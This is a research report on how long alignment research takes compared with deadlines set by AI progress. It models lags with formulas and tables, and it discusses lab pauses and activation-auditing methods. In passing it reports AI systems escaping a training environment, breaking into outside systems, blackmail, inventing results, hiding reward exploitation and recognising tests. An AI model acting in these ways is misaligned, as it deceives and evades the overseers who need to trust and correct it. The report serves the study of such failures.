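| Further change | New total in months | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments take no time at all | 18 | 2.0 times |
| Idea and measurement go four times as fast, instead of twice | 16.2 | 2.2 times |
| Adoption and training schedule each take half as long | 13.2 | 2.7 times |

The tenfold figure is an assumption, since neither experiment at Anthropic compared agents with people over a whole project. The figure is more plausible when each trial is short. In the August experiment, 150 half-hour training runs split across five GPUs would take 15 hours. If each run took three days, the same search would take 90 days, no matter how fast the agents wrote their code.

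Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem, because some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running, and looking for quick measurements that predict the results of slow ones. More GPUs would also help, but alignment researchers have to compete for them with everyone else at a lab.

The formula can also overstate the gain when stages overlap.

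### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

A faster result is worth less if it is more likely to be wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

Under one plan, each generation of AI helps to align the next. Before deploying a new model, people need to estimate the chance that it is secretly pursuing its own goals. They can't safely give it real power and wait to see what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can infer from this evidence about the new model. They have no known answer to check that judgment against, and people tend to get such judgments wrong in systematic ways.

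Combining the evidence is a separate problem. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading could be at least 10 percent. A safety assessment that treated the studies as independent would be far too confident, even if each study had stated its own uncertainty correctly.

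Human researchers make both kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. Copies of one model share blind spots. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to review, and some of their later arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

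In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible ether, but physicists abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. But if an AI model is dangerous enough, researchers might discover the error only after the model's deployment has caused a catastrophe.

The simplest reply is to automate only work whose measure of success is fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues make this case for their own experiment, which used benchmarks rather than human opinions to judge whether a method worked. This protects the search for a method, but people still have to judge whether a good score means a model will behave well in use.

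Labs could also train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing new ones. This improvement would be hard to confirm because labs would need a reliable way to judge the new tests. If they had one, they could have used it to train the agent to design tests directly.

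Another option is to break a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check, as debate and similar methods try to do. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But some parts would still be hard to judge, and current proposals have no good way to recombine pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

According to Africa, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful and thinks independent lines of evidence could make safety cases reasonably checkable. Evidence from different methods, teams and models would be less likely to fail all at once. Some researchers doubt this would be enough for a superintelligent system, because aligning one might require arguments that no person could evaluate.

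Bowkis and colleagues also propose research that a funder could support now. For example, researchers could give an agent the notes from the middle of a research project that finished after the agent's training data ended, then compare the agent's conclusions with what the project found. This would measure the agent's judgment on difficult questions with known answers.

The argument is most persuasive for a final decision to trust a very capable model. It is weaker for a narrow method whose failures would show up in the next round of tests, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's AI errors are fairly easy to catch. Checking still takes time, though. If it added six months to the earlier example, the lag would be 25.2 months and the overall gain would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 times. A lab that skipped the checks would adopt the method sooner, but the funder would have to assume a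 lower chance that it works.

### Research that must happen in sequence

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a different objection in 2022, before AI agents could do much research. He argued that alignment is short of time for work that has to be done in sequence, and that adding researchers can't make up for the lack of time.

Soares gives a simplified example, with numbers meant only as an illustration, in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year projects that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four 25-year lines of work that adding people can't speed up, so the research would take 25 years even with unlimited staff.

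Soares's examples of sequential work come mostly from theory, such as Einstein's general relativity, which took one person years of concentrated thought. A field may need a new generation of researchers, trained in a half-right theory, before somebody finds a better one. Soares considered research on the behavior of existing models much easier to divide, because many people can do it at once.

Anthropic's experiments involved work of this easily divided kind, so their success doesn't refute the claim. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. This would work only where those months of research consist of many independent tasks.

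The newer evidence weakens the assumption that a long sequence of steps must take many years. The agents in the August experiment built on each other's results. When Chen and colleagues hid the agents' findings from one another in the work on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, although each figure comes from a single run. The order of the steps therefore seems to have mattered, but each step was short. Five agents tried about 150 methods in at most 48 hours, so each method took an agent less than two hours on average. If AI made every step ten times as fast, a 25-year sequence would take two and a half years without skipping any steps.

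Mathematical proofs are further evidence of a speed-up, since each step depends on earlier ones. But a mathematician usually starts with a precise statement to prove, while much of the sequence that Soares describes consists of finding the right concepts and questions. The evidence that AI speeds up that work is much weaker. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, and Anthropic's agents mostly settled on published techniques. If AI only doubled the speed, as Africa expects for making vague concerns precise, 25 years would become 12 and a half.

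Another response is that a complete theory may not be necessary. If practical methods can keep one generation of AI under control, that generation could help develop the methods for the next, and the theory could come later. Bowkis and colleagues criticize this plan, which works only if people can tell whether each generation is safe.

How much agents can speed up a particular project depends on what its next step requires. Agents can shorten the delay now if someone needs to write code or run experiments, but if the project needs an idea that nobody has had, a thousand agents may not find it much sooner than ten would.

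### The adjustment for each stage

The table gives rough speed-ups to try in the formula. They are judgments based on the evidence so far. A project that mixes both kinds of problem should use a figure in between. A speed-up of 1 means no change, and one below 1 means the stage takes longer.

| Stage | Problem with a trusted measure of success | Problem without one |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | About 2 | 1 to 2 |
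| Working method | Up to 10 with short experiments | 1 to 2 |
| Testing | 2 to 10 with short tests, close to 1 if each takes weeks | 1 or below, because of extra checking |
| Decision to adopt | 1 | 1 |
| Spread | 1 | 1 |

Agents might help a lab write up its evidence, but they don't remove its approval steps or bring forward its next training run. They could save more time by quickly rebuilding methods that stop working on a new model. The trial on the early Opus 4.8 suggests this is realistic for failures that researchers can already measure.

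Most of the early work on the concealment test belongs in the right-hand column. Agents can search for ways to catch a model that researchers have trained to hide something, but they are less help in deciding whether that model resembles one that learned to hide things without being trained to. Once researchers have settled on a convincing measure, the remaining work belongs in the left-hand column and could go much faster.

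People did almost all of the research behind the historical figures for medicine and defense, so those figures offer no precedent for this effect. The adjustment therefore shortens the lag estimated from either field, and a funder can apply the same speed-ups to both estimates. The speed-ups should apply only to work that agents can do on a computer, not to the years that doctors spent following patients or engineers spent building missiles. Shortening the lag by a year also leaves less than an extra year before the deadline, because AI is speeding up the development of more capable models too.

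## Comparing the lag with a deadline

The deadline for a piece of research is the point after which its result can no longer affect the outcome the researchers wanted to change. A drug that arrives ten years late still helps people who fall ill afterward, but an alignment method that arrives after the AI systems that needed it may help nobody, for example if those systems have already escaped human control.

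A deadline changes how much a given lag matters. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year until a better one replaces it 30 years from now. A ten-year delay would eliminate a third of the benefit. The estimated return on British heart research also fell gradually as the assumed lag grew. But an alignment method that a lab needs in five years and gets in six may lose all its value.

Some alignment work has no such deadline. Training that stops a model from giving dangerous medical advice helps new users whenever it arrives. Medicine and defense also have deadlines, since an epidemic can end before a vaccine is ready, and a war can end before a weapon is ready. The contrast in deadlines is greatest between a treatment for a lasting disease and a project to prevent an irreversible failure.

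### The chance of finishing in time

A funder rarely knows either the lag or the deadline exactly. If both are uncertain, a simple formula gives a starting estimate:

chance of finishing in time = d ÷ (d + l)

If the average time until the deadline, d, is five years, a project with an average lag, l, of 17 years has a 23 percent chance of finishing in time. A project with an average lag of 3 years has a 63 percent chance.

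The formula assumes that the two times are independent and that both follow an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, the chance of the event happening in the next month stays the same however long people have already waited. A 17-year average lag corresponds to a rate of 1/17 per year, and a five-year average deadline to a rate of 1/5. The chance that the project comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, or 1/17 divided by (1/17 + 1/5), which equals 5/22.

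Other assumptions about the spread give very different answers. The table keeps the same averages, with the deadline five years away.

| Assumption | Average lag of 17 years | Average lag of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lag and deadline both exponential | 23% | 63% |
| Lag made up of five equal exponential stages, deadline exponential | 7% | 57% |
| Lag fixed, deadline exponential | 3% | 55% |
| Lag exponential, deadline fixed | 25% | 81% |
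| Both fixed | 0% | 100% |

A project whose average lag is longer than the time left can succeed only if it is unusually quick or the deadline is unusually late. If its lag is exponentially distributed with an average of 17 years, it has a 25 percent chance of finishing within five years. A project with a fixed 17-year lag has no chance of finishing that soon, so it can succeed only if the deadline is late.

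The true spread probably lies between these cases. Medical lags vary widely, from 18 to 49 years even among the few that Hanney and colleagues followed. But a particular project usually has several stages that nobody can finish in a day, so a very short lag is less likely than the exponential distribution implies. If the stages can't overlap, the funder can calculate d ÷ (d + stage length) for each one and multiply the results, as in the table's second row.

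None of these figures includes the chance that the research fails. If a project has a 40 percent chance of ever producing a working method, and a 63 percent chance of doing so in time if it succeeds, its chance of producing a working method in time is 25 percent.

### When AI speeds up everything

Halving both the lag l and the deadline d leaves the result unchanged. A three-year lag with a five-year deadline gives 63 percent, and so does an 18-month lag with a 30-month deadline. Automation therefore improves the odds only if it shortens the lag by a larger factor than it shortens the time left.

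AI is already speeding up the development of its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as their average for 2021 to 2025. Writing code is only part of building a model, so progress has sped up by less. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

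That is close to the overall gain in the earlier partial speed-up example, where a three-year project finished 1.9 times as fast, in 19.2 months. If the deadline stayed at five years, this gain would raise the chance of finishing in time from 63 to 76 percent. If faster AI development also halved the time left, the chance would be 61 percent, slightly lower than with no automation.

Many forecasts of advanced AI already allow for some acceleration, so a funder who halves a five-year forecast to account for acceleration may count the same effect twice. The lag and the deadline are also likely to be related. If AI agents turn out to be excellent researchers, both will probably be short, so anyone whose plan assumes fast alignment research and slow progress in capabilities needs a reason to expect them together.

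### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts made in 2026 range from a few years to several decades. Paul Christiano, who worked on both learning from human preferences and debate, gave one of the most alarming at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Forbes Australia covered in November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel greatly shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave longer estimates in a debate that Patel published. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published the longest in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

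| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takes over from humans | High risk within three years |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Rapid, self-reinforcing progress makes AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
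| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that another year or two of the current trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

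Much of the disagreement is real, but these people are also forecasting different events. AI could match the best AI researchers long before it outperforms good professionals in every office job, because a single remaining job is enough to delay the second milestone. Christiano's forecast concerns a disaster, which might never happen even if the other milestones arrive early. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before most of the mathematical results that helped change Patel's mind.

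The funder has to decide which event would make a particular result useless. For the concealment test, that may be the point at which labs let AI agents run their research with little supervision, since an undetected scheming model could then influence every later model. Patel's forecast about AI researchers is the closest to that event. The deadline for a project to help banks supervise their AI agents might be closer to the one for ordinary occupations.

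The formula uses an average, so the funder must first convert any median into one. In an exponential distribution, the average is the median divided by 0.69. The table applies this conversion to some of the dates above, treating Patel's estimate as a median.

| Median time left | Corresponding forecast | Chance for a 3-year average lag | Chance for a 17-year average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Patel, AI researchers | 49% | 15% |
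| 4 years | Patel, every field | 66% | 25% |
| 14 years | Erdil, full automation | 87% | 54% |
| 24 years | Experts, non-physical occupations | 92% | 67% |

Using the longer forecast less than doubles the short project's chance of finishing in time, but more than quadruples the long project's. A funder unsure which forecast to believe should average the chances rather than the dates. Suppose the average time left is equally likely to be 3 years or 35. The 17-year project has a 41 percent chance of finishing in time. Using the midpoint of 19 years would give 53 percent, which is too high because extra decades in the slow case can't make up for failure in the fast one.

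### Deadlines that move

AI companies can postpone a deadline by slowing down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so to some extent in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and early evidence suggested that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

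The next pause came within weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reinforcement learning resumed on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

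Anthropic's interruptions were less visible but sometimes longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, for about a month in April, the company froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. It had been producing new environments faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as rewarding a model for cheating. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In November, it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

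A pause gives alignment researchers extra time only if they can keep working. In August, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment experiments to secure environments first, but many experiments on Astra had to wait. The September pause stopped evaluations as well as training. If a two-week pause also stops alignment work for two weeks, it lengthens the lag by as much as it delays the deadline, so the researchers gain no time. The April freeze was more useful in this respect because employees spent it repairing the environments.

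A pause at one lab may not delay the deadline. If the danger is that any lab might build a system that escapes control, the deadline depends on which lab would build one first, and a competitor may keep training while the leader pauses.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period for every frontier lab. A lab with a significantly more capable model couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but argues for slowing down enough to proceed safely.

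For now, Anthropic has committed to waiting only 14 days per model generation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that this would add only 84 days in total if six more generations separate today's models from one that Anthropic can't stop. Häggström calls six generations optimistic and argues that Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

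The table adds six waits to a deadline that would otherwise be five years away on average. It assumes that all six come before the deadline, that alignment research continues throughout, and that labs don't make up the lost time afterward.

| Length of each wait | Total delay | Chance for a 3-year average lag | Chance for a 17-year average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | None | 63% | 23% |
| 14 days | 84 days | 65% | 24% |
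| 60 days | 360 days | 73% | 27% |
| 90 days | 540 days | 77% | 29% |

Anthropic's voluntary wait hardly changes the odds. The longest version of Amodei's proposal would help a three-year project considerably, but even 18 extra months would make little difference to a 17-year project.

The waiting period could also give alignment researchers sole use of the best model for a while, a benefit the table leaves out. Anthropic's commitment forbids using a new model for capabilities research, but not for alignment research. Having the model to themselves would shorten alignment researchers' lag without bringing the deadline closer. The size of this benefit would depend on how strictly a lab separated the two kinds of research, since better training methods often serve both.

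Congress may never require a delay. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. A funder can reasonably add a few weeks to the deadline for delays that labs have already announced, but should treat the longer proposed delays as a separate scenario with its own probability.

### Whether urgency shortens the lag

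A close deadline may also lead people to spend more money, run stages at the same time or accept weaker evidence. The COVID-19 vaccines and the atomic bomb are the best-known examples of such emergency research, and how quickly they seem to have been developed depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

| Case | Starting point | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 | Researchers inject mRNA into mice and the animals' cells make the protein it encodes, 1990 | 30 years |
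| | Researchers modify mRNA so that it provokes less inflammation, 2005 | 15 years |
| | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence, January 2020 | 11 months |
| Atomic bomb | Discovery of the neutron, 1932 | 13 years |
| | Discovery of nuclear fission, December 1938 | Under 7 years |
| | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Project, August 1942 | 3 years |

An mRNA vaccine gives cells the instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, so the immune system learns to recognize it. By January 2020, researchers knew how to modify the mRNA and carry it into cells inside tiny fat particles. They had also learned from work on a related coronavirus how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape. They already had the approach and needed the new virus's genetic sequence to finish the design.

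The emergency mainly shortened the work that came afterward. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, began a trial with about 30,000 people in July and received emergency authorization in the United States in December. Companies planned each trial before the previous one had ended, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus was also spreading so quickly that the trials soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Amlodipine and olanzapine took 12 to 13 years to go from the start of phase I to a first research review, although that is a different endpoint from emergency authorization.

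Research and production are harder to separate in the case of the bomb. Physicists had discovered fission before the war, and the machines that separated some of the uranium were based on the particle accelerators of the 1930s. But nobody produced a self-sustaining chain reaction until December 1942, four months after the Army set up the project. In July 1944, the laboratory at Los Alamos had to abandon one design for a plutonium bomb because the material would have set it off too early. The laboratory moved most of its effort to another design and tested it a year later. Urgency therefore sped up some difficult research as well as production.

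The Manhattan Project could move quickly partly because it built plants for several ways of producing fissile material at once, at enormous cost, before knowing which was best. The physicists also had a precise goal and could measure whether a reaction was sustaining itself. Alignment researchers have a comparable advantage when they try to reduce a well-measured failure, but not when they are still working out how to recognize a failure.

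Three years is much less than the 11 years that GAO found for modern weapon programs, but the bomb still missed a deadline. Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test, and the United States used the weapon against Japan instead.

These examples also overstate how well urgency works, because people remember the emergency programs that succeeded. In 1984, after scientists had identified the virus that causes AIDS, the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Four decades later, there was still no licensed vaccine. AIDS drugs did move through trials unusually fast, but the emergency could shorten testing only where researchers had something promising to test.

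How much time an alignment project could save depends on which stages remain. Suppose a 17-year lag consists of ten years spent finding a working method and seven spent testing, approving and spreading it. If urgency cuts the last seven years to one, the chance of beating a deadline five years away on average rises from 23 to 31 percent. For a project that already has a working method, the same cut raises the chance from 42 to 83 percent.

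A frontier lab already skips much of the delay that urgency removes in medicine, so subtracting years for concentration and then again for urgency would count some of those years twice. Compared with medicine, urgency would therefore probably save only months more, in the late stages. Compared with a peacetime weapons program, it could save several years, but only on the parts that a lab hasn't already hurried.

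Faster testing can also miss rare harms. In April 2021, American regulators paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six of the almost seven million people who had received it developed a rare type of blood clot. No ordinary trial would have been large enough to reveal such a rare effect. The regulators could stop and investigate because each injection affected one person. A lab that gives a model control over important systems may not be able to stop and correct a rare failure in the same way.

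### Handing unfinished research to AI

Research that can't finish before the deadline may still have some value if AI can complete it. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues that future AI researchers will need to know which directions to pursue. If people have worked out only the directions that produce results quickly, AI will have to rely more on its own judgment about the rest. Even a very incomplete research program could serve as a prompt, and the better people understand it, the better they can direct AI and judge its work.

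The argument applies most clearly to the mathematical theory of agents, which may need decades of human work. The funder needn't believe those decades are available, because the aim is to make as much progress as possible before AIs become capable researchers, even if nobody can use the result yet.

This changes when the human part of the lag ends. Suppose a theory project would take people 17 years on average, but after three years they could state its main question precisely enough for agents to take over. If agents did the other 14 years of work ten times as fast, the total would fall to 4.4 years, and the chance of meeting a deadline five years away on average would rise from 23 to 53 percent. If agents had only a 40 percent chance of taking up the question, and people otherwise continued alone, the chance of meeting the deadline would be 35 percent.

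Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter who disagreed, guessed that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such research by about a factor of ten. Deep theory takes time away from work on existing models or on policy. Misguided theory could also mislead the AI that inherits it. Charbel-Raphaël added that researchers who enjoy long-term theory have a motive to justify continuing it.

Anthropic's automated researchers mostly refined published techniques, which is some evidence for both sides. It shows that earlier human work can guide agents, as Nesov's argument requires. But agents that stay so close to what people have written might also repeat its mistakes.

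Someone also has to assign the research to the agents. In the comments on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, one commenter warned that labs' agents are unlikely to pursue a research program that the labs' leaders don't respect. Another replied that this hardly matters as long as at least one company sells access to a nearly state-of-the-art model, because outside researchers can then use it to do the work themselves. Others doubted that such access would last, since labs might keep their computing power for their own research or restrict models that are too useful for cyberattacks. If progress sped up enough, a model only 90 days behind could also be far less capable than the newest one.

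The July and September incidents gave labs stronger reasons to restrict their best models, which makes the worry about access more plausible. An unfinished project is therefore a better investment if a lab already wants the answer or if outsiders can complete it with ordinary models.

Another objection is that the AI doing the work may not be trustworthy. One commenter concluded that it is most valuable to prepare a way to verify an approach and information about whether it can work at all. Agents given a half-finished essay can produce something that merely sounds convincing, but people can check the agents' work against a precise theorem, a set of known failures or a test with hidden answers. A funder who accepts Nesov's argument could pay for those first and leave work that mostly needs programming until agents can do it cheaply.

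### Whether short timelines deserve priority

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions the view that a funder should plan for the earliest plausible deadline because the danger is greatest then and the fewest people are prepared. It distinguishes a scenario's likelihood from its leverage, meaning how much good a person could do if the scenario happened. The note compares worlds in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

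The case for focusing on 2027 is that AI takeover is probably more likely with so little preparation, and that few other people will have had time to work on it. A later date gives researchers more time to learn which approaches work, and lets money and staff accumulate. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a major source of funding and researchers for AI safety, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years.

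Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future without one is likely to go well. Forethought estimates that, assuming no takeover, the future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. One reason is that a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The future is also 55 to 90 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, mainly because Forethought expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045.

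On these figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should favor the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders are less likely to, because turning money into trained people and working organizations takes time. Forethought advises funders who want to prevent takeover to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035.

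The estimates combine two people's guesses about matters such as the chance of a coup. Forethought acknowledges that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could put the 2027 scenario ahead. The argument about funders depends less on those guesses because, however much the future turns out to be worth, a new organization needs time to hire.

The table below treats each scenario as a fixed deadline at the end of the year, with time counted from December 2026. It gives the chance that a project with an exponentially distributed lag finishes before that deadline. The last column shows how many times more valuable the slower project's result would have to be for the two projects to be equally good investments.

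| Automation complete by the end of | 3-year average lag | 17-year average lag | Extra value the slower project needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 28% | 6% | 5 times |
| 2035 | 95% | 41% | 2.3 times |
| 2045 | More than 99% | 67% | 1.5 times |

A slow project can therefore be a good investment even for a funder who takes short timelines seriously, if its result would be worth several times as much. The funder still has to decide how likely each scenario is, which Forethought deliberately leaves open. A funder who thinks 2027 very likely might pay for the concealment test now and hold some money back for a year, when it can go to a project whose lag has become easier to estimate.

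## A worked estimate for three kinds of alignment research

A funder can now start with a medical lag and estimate a whole project's chance of finishing in time. The three projects below differ mainly in how easily researchers can measure success. All the lags and chances are illustrative because many of the inputs are guesses, but the same steps would work with better numbers.

Each estimate begins with the time a project would take if people did all the research, the models stayed the same, and adoption worked as it does in medicine. The first three stages use figures for alignment work, because medical testing is largely following patients, which alignment researchers don't have to do. The last two stages use figures from the medical timelines, which are the same for every project. The low case uses the timeline for olanzapine, with four years to a policy and no further wait. The high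 case uses the one for the talking therapy for depression, with 12 years to a policy and ten more to a roll-out. The middle case uses the median for each stage across all six timelines, which gives six years to a policy and one more to a roll-out.

The estimate adjusts the medical timeline in three ways. First, because a few companies decide whether to adopt a method, one lab's decision and next release replace the two medical stages, taking 1, 6 or 24 months. Second, the estimate adds time for rebuilding the method as models change. Third, it assumes that AI shortens the research and the rebuilding, but not the lab's decision or its release schedule. The lag ends when the first lab adopts the method.

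### A post-training method for a measured failure

This project would train a model to stop a bad behavior that researchers can already measure, such as ignoring security warnings. It succeeds if the behavior becomes rare in a released model and the model doesn't get worse in other ways.

Such failures can become much less common from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on July 9, eight weeks before the card for GPT-6 Astra. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a warning in 64 percent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 percent. In another, testers placed a vulnerable server beside a very hard hacking task and told neither model to attack it. Sol attacked the server 55.4 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI built the first test after Astra's training had ended and didn't train Astra on imitations of the second, so the improvement probably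 didn't come only from training on the tests.

Eight weeks is still not the lag of any one method, because OpenAI had changed Astra's pretraining data, its grading and much else at once, and some of that work must have begun before July. The improvement also had limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

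Anthropic's work on blackmail is a better basis for the low estimate because it has a start and an end. Four months passed between the first public report of the behavior and the release of a model that almost never showed it.

| Months (illustration) | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1 | 2 | 6 | Judgment |
| Working method | 1 | 5 | 15 | Judgment |
| Testing | 1 | 3 | 9 | Judgment |
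| Decision to adopt | 48 | 72 | 144 | Evidence from medicine |
| Spread | 0 | 12 | 120 | Evidence from medicine |
| **Starting total** | 51 | 94 | 294 | |
| **After allowing for few companies** | 4 | 16 | 54 | Low total from the blackmail case, the rest judgment |
| **After allowing for changing models** | 4 | 17 | 59 | Judgment: adds 0, 1 or 5 months |
| **After allowing for AI researchers** | 2 | 9 | 34 | Judgment, guided by Anthropic's agent experiments |

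The last row assumes that AI makes the idea stage twice as fast, the method and any rebuilding five times as fast, and testing three times as fast. In the middle column, removing the medical approval stages saves 78 months and AI saves about eight. The lab's decision and release take up six of the nine months that remain.

### A way of auditing a model's internal computation

This project would look for hidden motives in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works, instead of relying on what it writes. The funder's concealment test could take this form.

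Anthropic already uses one such method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two modified copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other reconstructs the activation from the text alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information about the activation the text must contain.

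The method helped Anthropic examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of that model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The texts suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in another language. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the texts also showed signs in more than 5 percent of transcripts that the model thought it was in a test. In seven of those ten, it never wrote this down.

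Internal auditing has since become a regular part of Anthropic's assessments. The company gave a Claude-based investigator this tool to audit Claude Opus 5, whose system card it published in July, and again in September to audit Claude Mythos 5.1. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 claimed that a game strategy had won in its trial runs, but the texts described the model as inventing the result. Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment, but the activations in that analysis came from an early version of the model, not the released one.

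Regular use doesn't mean the method is reliable. The texts it produces often contain false details, so the researchers who use it look for themes that recur. In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents investigated a model trained to exploit errors in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. The method helped the agents find the cause even without the training data, while the sparse autoencoder, an older tool that breaks activations down into learned features, didn't reliably help.

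In a later experiment, reported in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers began training a small model's autoencoder with deliberately false descriptions. It ended up explaining 68 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 percent for a normally trained one, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Rebuilding the activations accurately therefore doesn't show that the text is true. Anthropic's larger version makes far more plausible statements, so the result may not carry over in full.

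Other labs may be further behind. OpenAI based its alignment findings for Astra on the model's behavior and written reasoning, and said it was investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring. Goodfire's study of the internal workings of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI announced in November, could change this.

| Months (illustration) | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
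| Idea | 3 | 6 | 12 | Judgment |
| Working method | 6 | 24 | 60 | High figure from the five years that eliciting latent knowledge has remained unsolved, the rest judgment |
| Testing | 3 | 12 | 36 | Judgment |
| Decision to adopt | 48 | 72 | 144 | Evidence from medicine |
| Spread | 0 | 12 | 120 | Evidence from medicine |
| **Starting total** | 60 | 126 | 372 | |
| **After allowing for few companies** | 13 | 48 | 132 | Judgment |
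| **After allowing for changing models** | 13 | 54 | 156 | Judgment: adds 0, 6 or 24 months |
| **After allowing for AI researchers** | 8 | 32 | 96 | Judgment |

Here AI makes the idea stage 1.5 times as fast and the method and rebuilding stages three times as fast. It doesn't speed up testing, which still depends on human judgment. The middle column allows for one new model that breaks the method. Training a new autoencoder for each model is routine, so it doesn't count as a break.

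### A mathematical theory of agents' goals

This project would prove general results about how AI agents form goals during training and whether they keep them. A lab might eventually use the results to predict a model's goals before training it.

Mathematicians have made more progress on what agents believe than on what they want. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about recovering an agent's beliefs from its choices. Suppose an agent that wants to cure patients can choose between treatment A, which works only on patients with a certain condition, and treatment B, which works equally well on everyone. Researchers vary the share of patients with the condition and watch when the agent switches. If it switches to A once half the patients have the condition, it must believe that A is twice as effective as B for those patients. By repeating this process,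 researchers can reconstruct all the agent's beliefs about cause and effect that matter to its goal.

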